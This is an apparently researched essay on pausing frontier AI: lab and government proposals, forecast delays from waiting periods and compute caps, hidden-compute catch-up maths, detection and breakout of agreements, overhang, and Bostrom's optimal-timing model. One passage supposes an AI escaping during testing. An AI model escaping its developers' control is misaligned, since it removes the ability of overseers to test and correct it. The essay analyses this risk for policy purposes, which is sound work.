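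He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which needs no cooperation from competitors.

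In the second essay, published in November, Amodei set out principles for legislation but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he wants its benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Verification might change his view that a pause is infeasible, because that depends on what other companies and states would do. His view that a pause is undesirable is harder to negotiate over, because someone who thinks careful development is safe enough has less to gain from a halt, even if everyone complies.

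OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they understood and monitored their models better. One limit would be based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think that a temporary limit of this kind would help, though less than other forms of pacing, and that companies could find ways around it. Leaders at two leading rival companies now want a shared limit on progress, but they have not agreed on one.

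### What governments have done

Governments could provide the assurance that the companies say they lack. In late September 2026, world leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches in the institute's *Statement* but said they offered too few practical measures. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate and agree on common standards for testing models. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

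A week later, Trump hosted the heads of American technology companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The companies endorsed four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The text leaves room for later laws. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord doesn't slow any of the companies down, but it may make it easier to see what they are doing, which any later limit would require.

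Contacts with China have done little to address the pace of AI development. A state visit in September led to steps towards a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for these steps and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, and it gives officials a reason to talk. But neither country could use it to verify that the other had stopped training a dangerous model. China's view of the risk is hard to judge from outside. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, though its author is unsure how much weight to give it.

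It is therefore unclear whether the most important companies and governments would stop. Many researchers and some company leaders would like everyone to slow down together. The American government has so far rejected the international rules that would let them, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to stop if the other does. Grace argued in 2022 that such a stalemate leaves room for hope, because if only fear of China keeps the US from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and vice versa.

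### What one company can buy by acting alone

Along with his November essay, Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. One was to delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment first and was not responding to an incident. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

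Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days with each model that advances the frontier, a version of the waiting period Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not impressed. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85 to reflect a much smaller slowdown.

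The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of the pacing proposals, has estimated the effects of these measures. Lifland reports median figures for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, matches the best human AI researchers and so automates AI research completely. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
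|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is continuing its research during those weeks, so its staff and its AIs can keep finding better methods to use in the next training run.

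Waiting periods slow AI research by keeping the newest AI out of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are shorter than one might expect because researchers can still use the previous AI, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delays are longer than a single waiting period because slower research at each stage also holds up later stages. Their results roughly agree with Lifland's, but both used the same model, so the agreement is a check on the calculation rather than independent evidence.

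Lifland makes some generous assumptions in that model. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, including those too small for a company to announce as a new model. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that it stays in force throughout the intelligence explosion, though Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. He also warns that each median comes from a wide range of possible results.

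The forecasts also depend on how much AI is already speeding up research, and for this Lifland and colleagues relied on an uncertain estimate from METR. If AI contributes less than they think, keeping the newest model out of research will delay progress less, although the dangerous milestones would probably also be further away. The forecast delays also apply to only one path of development. If Anthropic waits and a competitor a few weeks behind doesn't, the competitor may reach those milestones first. The world would then gain at most those few weeks, unless the competitor was relying on Anthropic's progress.

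Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. The 60- to 90-day rule would fall well short of that, even if it applied to everyone. The cap on research computing that Dean and Larsen favour comes closer, since they roughly estimate that it would add about a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

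The remaining disagreement is about who should move first and how far. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. If these arguments are right, the US loses less by waiting while China rushes than the simple game suggests.

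Lifland proposes a much bolder use of this room than Amodei does. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard for a joint slowdown. He would have the US resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind. The plan suits a stag hunt, where one side can persuade a doubtful partner by giving something up first. If the Chinese government doesn't believe in the danger, the US would lose part of its lead finding that out.

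## How long a pause could hold

If the US and China did agree to stop, the pause would have to last long enough to be useful while the conditions that made it possible kept changing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could recover it. Barnett thinks several of the political losses are reversible. A government that refuses inspections, for example, can change its mind. Chips would be difficult to track down once they had spread among many unknown owners. The discovery of better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo, and nobody can tell in advance how much of either would be too much.

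Better algorithms are especially important because they weaken the controls on chips. As algorithms improve, a project with a few uncounted chips may eventually be able to train a dangerous model.

### How fast a small project could catch up

Suppose the best model at the start of a pause took an amount of compute *C* to train, and a hidden project can spend only a fraction *r* of that. The leading developers have stopped, so the hidden project has a fixed target. Let *h* be the time in which better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance. After *t* months, matching the frozen frontier takes *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the project catches up when this has fallen to *r* × *C*. That happens when

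*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*r*).

Carlsmith does this kind of calculation with an *h* of about 8 months, an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). With that value, a project with 10% of the leader's compute catches up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. Each further tenfold cut in compute adds only about another 27 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted their estimate to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using standard tests of how well a model predicts text. Their 95% interval for *h* is about 5 to 14 months, which gives a catch-up time of 17 to 47 months at 10% of the compute and 33 to 93 months at 1%. They studied only pretraining, so their estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning.

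Newer estimates vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how fast the compute needed for the whole process of building a model falls, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions an estimate of about 6-fold for modern models, and the highest estimate Barnett cites is 60-fold.

Other research suggests slower progress, particularly for anyone with little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Together the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to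 two changes that help large models more than small ones: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Extrapolating to large models, they estimate a yearly factor of about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues report 1.5 for small-scale training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
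|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale pretraining | 1.5× | 68 months | 136 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | 2.1× | 37 months | 74 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 27 months | 53 months |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 22 months | 44 months |
| Modern models, 2025 estimate | 6× | 15 months | 31 months |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| Highest cited by Barnett | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

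A hidden project would not necessarily progress at the slowest of these rates. By small scales, Gundlach and colleagues mean training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP. The MIRI treaty lets anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them, and those could do about 50 million times as much in a year. Gundlach and colleagues' argument about discovery is more relevant to a pause. A method that works only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may never learn that it works.

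The formula also assumes that the hidden project starts with the leader's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. With an *h* of 8 months, a team at that disadvantage would need almost four more years to catch up. It could avoid the delay by stealing the better methods or hiring someone who knows them, so how well companies protect their methods may matter about as much as how many chips go uncounted.

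Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A hidden team with 10% of the leader's compute that immediately made a discovery of this size would catch up in 4 months instead of 27. Inspectors would have little warning, whereas steady progress would give them time to tighten the limits. A kind of AI that needed far less compute than deep learning could make limits on training useless, and no one can use the historical trend to estimate how likely that is.

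### How a pause would change the speed of research

All these estimates come from a period in which AI companies were hiring researchers and buying chips as fast as they could. A pause would stop most of that work, and Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow as a result, though nobody has measured by how much. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses another researcher's assumption that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under a halt like MIRI's, compared with a threefold improvement today. At the 50% rate, which is also the rate in the top row of the table, a project with 10% of the compute would need more than five and a half years to catch up.

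AI that does AI research could have the opposite effect. People could still use existing models during the pause. If those models doubled the historical rate of algorithmic progress, roughly the speed-up METR estimates at Anthropic, *h* would fall to 4 months and the catch-up times to 13 and 27 months. A hidden project would probably gain less than Anthropic, because it would have to divide its few chips between running the models and testing their ideas.

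The larger danger is that each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this process could keep speeding up without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. If it passed 15% before a pause began, the catch-up formula would be far too optimistic, since *h* would keep shrinking.

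One reason to start a pause early is that it would become harder to enforce once a model could automate AI research. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller clusters, and they couldn't verify that the model's developer had deleted every copy. Limits on what human researchers may study would also achieve much less.

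### Finding hidden chips and hidden research

Even a small cluster of hidden chips uses enough electricity to attract attention. With cooling, a cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. Parshall, who studied the US power grid, finds that a cluster with its own meter would almost always stand out. Power companies already look for people who use or steal unusual amounts of electricity. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%.

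A cluster inside a large factory wouldn't stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the US would need about as many visits as it now makes to check workplace safety, around 30,000 a year. The analysis excludes sites that generate their own power off the grid. It also assumes the government wants to find the chips, so it doesn't cover a government hiding its own project.

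If developers learn to train one large model across many small clusters, inspectors may have to look for clusters that the rules now allow. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, and lowering the permitted size if that isn't enough. Each reduction would bring more ordinary owners under inspection.

Research is harder to find because it needs no special factory or power line. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most illegal research within its own borders, as governments already do with some work on dangerous pathogens. Checking is harder between countries that don't trust each other. The US might become confident that China had no secret data centres and still not know whether a state laboratory was developing better algorithms on uncounted chips. A country that was complying would also have trouble proving it. Barnett expects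 that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes, whether or not those programmes involve AI.

Carlsmith worries that this could restart the race in secret. Each government might prefer that nobody work on algorithms, but if it can't check on the others, it may assume they are still working on them and do the same. Their progress would limit how long the pause could last. Governments that foresaw this might break the agreement early or never sign it.

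Inspectors would have some evidence of secret research. Few people can advance the most capable models, so if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme, others might notice. Most research on algorithms also still takes a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues add that an unfamiliar method in an approved training run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. But a state could avoid leaving that clue by keeping its discoveries out of inspected data centres. To be certain that nobody was doing forbidden research, inspectors would need monitoring so intrusive that it would itself be dangerous.

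### When a member breaks away

A major power that broke the agreement would start with far more than 1% of the leader's compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If both pause but the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. This is because most of its progress had come from copying the leader, and less remains to copy as it gets closer.

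This margin shrinks if both countries keep installing chips during the pause. The longer the follower waits before breaking the pause, the more compute it has when it resumes. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that resumes after a year of compliance catches up in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs only 5.7. The leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme within that time, so monitoring has to become faster and more expensive.

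Gan then asks how long both countries would find the monitoring worth its cost. At the start of the example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a country that tried it anyway would succeed about two times in three. As the margin shrinks, the same deterrence costs more, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement fail from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these durations aren't forecasts, but the example does show a weakness in any pause that limits training while letting chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year joint pause from 2035, would need a way around this weakness, perhaps limits on chip production, which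 the MIRI treaty would allow.

A country could also leave the pause openly. Carlsmith mentions changes of political leadership as one possible cause, and Barnett expects that a war between the US and China would rule out even basic diplomacy over AI. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that left that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI and governments would be more likely to sign, but they accept that this makes a quick breakout easier.

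### The overhang objection

Unused chips could cause trouble even if a pause ended as planned. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year. If that continued through a ten-year pause, a dollar would buy about 58 times as much at the end as at the start. Developers suddenly free to use that computing power could pass quickly through several levels of capability, with little time to find and correct problems at each one. Critics of a pause call these unused resources an overhang, which could also include algorithms that researchers had thought of but hadn't been allowed to try at scale.

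*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a model in which an overhang can reduce the risk. During the pause, people live for longer with the current AI, which carries some danger each month. Afterwards, the developer has more compute and moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels, so people spend less time exposed to each. An early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points in this model, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. But in the model, making the same advance twice as fast adds no danger overall. People who worry about an overhang usually think that speed itself adds danger, because it leaves less time to react. If they are right, even the early pause could add risk.

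Governments could also keep the overhang small. They could restrict research along with training, as the MIRI treaty proposes, and limit how many chips factories make. After the pause, they could keep some limits in force so that developers had to advance in the kind of steps Carlsmith favours. These measures work only if the controls last. If the agreement collapses, developers can use everything they have accumulated at once, and nobody will be able to slow them down.

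### What permanence would demand

The longer a pause has to last, the more reliable it has to be. The table shows how likely a pause regime would be to survive if its chance of collapsing, from any cause, were the same every year. The three yearly chances used are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
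| 10% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If the regime had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would probably last five years but would have only even odds of lasting 34. Any constant yearly risk, however small, would eventually end a permanent ban. A ban could last for ever only if the risk kept falling fast enough. For example, if the yearly risk started at 2% and halved steadily every decade, the risks would add up to about 0.29, and the chance of lasting for ever would be *e*^(−0.29), or about 75%.

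The risk could fall as inspectors gained experience, governments got used to the rules, and fewer people remembered how to build the most advanced systems. But if algorithms kept improving, the risk would probably rise. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, after ten years 16 H100s could train the same model in about 29 hours. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would need more than three years. After a decade, a limit on chips could still be somewhat useful at the slower rate of progress, but hardly useful at the faster one.

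Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could design a compute-based regime that would hold for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway. But he thinks a pause lasting decades could fail because algorithms are difficult to restrict.

Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. They believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025. But they warn that it gets harder to enforce as AI advances, and they don't promise that it would last as long as necessary. Barnett thinks any pause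 of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. MIRI's hope for a pause lasting decades therefore depends on rivals being able to enforce those limits on each other, and Carlsmith doubts that part of the plan most.

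## What delay costs and what it buys

Even if governments could maintain a pause for decades, they might not want to. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation during the pause. A year of delay is worthwhile only if it makes superintelligence safer by enough to outweigh these deaths and risks.

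Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, treated delay as a trade-off between a background risk, which builds up while people wait, and the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to worry about AI, goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe rather than wait for long.

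### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose a launch either kills everyone, with probability *R*, or succeeds, and that all the value lies in reaching a success. If the background risk is *b* a year, the chance of getting there by launching after *t* years is *e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *R*). Another year of waiting raises 1 − *R* by however much *R* falls that year, but it also shrinks the whole product by a fraction *b*. Waiting therefore pays while

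yearly fall in *R* > *b* × (1 − *R*).

The right side includes 1 − *R* because anyone who dies while waiting loses only a chance of a good outcome, and that chance is small if the launch would probably have failed.

For example, suppose *R* starts at 30% and falls as 0.3 × *e*^(−0.2*t*), losing about 18% of its value each year. It initially falls at a rate of 6 percentage points a year, but after a decade the rate is only 0.8 points a year. Launching immediately gives a 70% chance of success. The table shows how much waiting could raise that chance, using Bostrom's figure for background risk and two from Carlsmith.

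| Background risk per year | Best delay | *R* at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, for an individual) | 5 years | 11% | 79% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, for an individual) | 11 years | 4% | 89% |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, for civilisation) | 20 years | 0.5% | 97% |

If the starting risk were 60% instead of 30%, each delay would grow by only 3.5 years, the time *R* takes to halve. How fast *R* falls matters more. If it fell a tenth as fast, an individual facing a 2.5% background risk should want to launch immediately, because waiting would add more risk of death than it removed, whereas a civilisation facing 0.1% should wait 92 years.

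### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *R*) × 1,400 > 40, where *R* is the risk of extinction. This holds as long as the risk is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 33%.

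Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk declines. His formula for the best delay implies that people should launch when *R* has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

In this expression, the target depends on how fast research is reducing the danger, not on the starting risk. The starting risk affects how long people have to wait for *R* to reach the target. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with the target worked out from his formula.

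| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when *R* reaches | Delay if *R* starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4, an error that a reader found by rerunning the model. Waits are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the risk is very high and falls slowly.

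Bostrom tests how much these results depend on what people value. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises to 11.3 years, because distant centuries then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it drops to 6.7 years. If extra years also matter less to someone who already has many, it rises to 8.4 years. At this rate of progress, none of these changes extends the best delay to decades, but at slower rates some do.

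Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers could then test that system and use it to help them. In one scenario, such a system already exists, and research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and the risk roughly halves in that time. In another scenario, the system is five years away. For most starting risks, people would then do better to follow Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by building the system sooner and then pausing.

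The paper's practical advice depends on how soon advanced AI arrives, though people often read it as a case for acceleration. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, there is little left to speed up and the advice to pause matters more. A 1.3-year pause is several times longer than the roughly four months that a 60-day waiting period would add.

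The strategy's main weakness is that the model puts all the danger from AI at launch. An AI could also escape during testing, and that risk makes it much less attractive to build one quickly in order to study it. The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* avoids this problem by also counting the danger from existing AI during a pause.

Bostrom's model of safety testing has a similar limit, since it treats the tests themselves as harmless. In the model, testing improves on a fixed launch date because people can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

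### How dangerous it is to wait

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is much too high. He divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people, which gives 0.75%. He hasn't fully traced the difference, but it probably comes from how deaths are spread over time. Most people alive today are fairly young, so they can have 40 years left on average even though few of them will die soon. Bostrom's constant rate implies that 12% of people would die during a five-year delay, whereas fewer than 4% would at the current rate. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, today's population would age and its death rate would eventually rise past Bostrom's figure.

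Waiting is less harmful if something other than superintelligence can keep people alive. Some critics asked why Bostrom's paper ignores cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith answers that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the background risk, and he thinks the real chance is well below that. Halving Bostrom's 2.5% background risk would lengthen the best delay in the first example from 5 years to 8.

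Better medicine could matter more. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive. AI tools might help find such a treatment. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates how likely this medical breakthrough is, although he accepts that it would change his answer considerably.

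Carlsmith uses a background risk to civilisation as a whole of 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% for dangers other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. But a large risk from AI justifies further delay only while that risk is still falling, and McAleese notes that a war or a stock of unused hardware could make it rise.

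The background risk may not stay constant either. AI could give many more people the skills to make biological weapons before anyone has adequate defences. If this raised civilisation's background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best delay in the example would fall from 20 years to 9. Carlsmith sees this as an argument for pausing early, if there is to be a pause. Bostrom's argument favours a late pause, because researchers would then have a better system to study, but he agrees that a more dangerous world would be a reason to keep the pause short. Which of them is right depends on whether safety research or the spread of dangerous skills would speed up more as AI approached superintelligence.

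Carlsmith adds that a safe superintelligence might not make the world safe straight away. If the years after its arrival were still dangerous, *b* should include only the background risk that the superintelligence would remove, and the best delay would be longer.

He concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the concern is civilisation or individuals. He thinks research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would insist on something like a formal proof of safety, or who would wait even if the risk were 1% or less, without asking how fast it was falling. At a risk of 1%, delay can remove at most one percentage point. That would justify waiting no more than 16 months for individuals with a background risk of 0.75%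 a year, or ten years for a civilisation with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

### People alive now and people who might live later

Much of the gap between a delay of five years and one of twenty comes from a moral choice. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future also count, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission.

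In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complex morality and thinks the view's implications are worth working out separately. He also pointed out that voters and governments spend far more on the living than on people who will live centuries from now.

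Another commenter argued that giving full weight to more than 10²³ possible future people makes the interests of everyone alive today negligible, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. But few people give future generations either full weight or none, and a little concern for them is enough to change Bostrom's results. One reader reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 more years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers.

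The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper doesn't even capture what living people want, because they care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending. Bostrom does consider families, and expects their wishes for one another to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers. He left the point about the world ending to a separate study of how to minimise existential risk.

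Another reader's thought experiment shows how much that leaves out. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on life expectancy as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would consider the second launch monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the 97% threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of what his first model leaves out.

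Living people also have different interests. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A society that gives priority to its worst-off members would then have a reason to hurry. But Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65.

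The argument from poverty also assumes that everyone would live longer. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. That gain would justify only a tiny risk of extinction.

### When never launching is best

The stopping rule assumes that nearly all the value lies on the far side of a successful launch. Without that assumption, it can be best never to launch. Let *w* be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a fraction of the value of a future with a safe one. If research has stalled and *R* won't fall any further, never launching is better whenever

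*w* > 1 − *R*.

Never launching is better if a future without superintelligence is worth more than 70% of the alternative when *R* stays at 30%, or more than 10% when *R* stays at 90%. In Bostrom's first model, this share, *w*, is 40/1,400, or about 3%, so he finds that people should launch at any risk up to 97%. Valuing each year 3% less than the one before raises *w* to 56%, and never launching is then better if the risk stays anywhere above 44%.

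For a civilisation, *w* depends largely on whether it could become safer by other means. With a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, it would last 1,000 years on average, which may be a small part of the time it could have had. If better government and defences against pandemics kept reducing that risk, it might last far longer, and *w* might be close to 1.

Carlsmith would accept safety without the benefits of superintelligence if necessary. But he writes in his essay on restraint that permanently losing the main benefits could be catastrophic, and that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. The stopping rule helps explain why. A ten-year delay would give up limited benefits, but a permanent ban would give up all of them, including any protection superintelligence might offer against other disasters. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.1% a year, it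 would be about 1% over a decade but 63% over a thousand years.

One objection is that people would lose much less from a ban on superintelligent agents if they could get most of the benefits from the substitutes Carlsmith lists, such as AI tools and enhanced human minds.

A second objection is that the loss is catastrophic only for people who wanted that future. Commenters on Bostrom's paper pointed out that societies give radical life extension almost no priority, and that many people reject it on religious or cultural grounds. Carlsmith concedes that people can dispute the moral assumption that a superintelligent future should be civilisation's main goal. But the argument from other disasters doesn't depend on that assumption, because people who don't want to live for 1,400 years still want to protect their grandchildren from pandemics.

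Defenders of a ban can also argue that giving up superintelligence is reversible, unlike extinction. A later generation could change its mind, so the loss would become permanent only if every generation made the same choice. Bostrom worries that this could happen without any generation deciding on a permanent ban. Leaders will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each generation of them may have its own reasons to delay the launch for a few more decades.

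## How enforcing restraint could concentrate power

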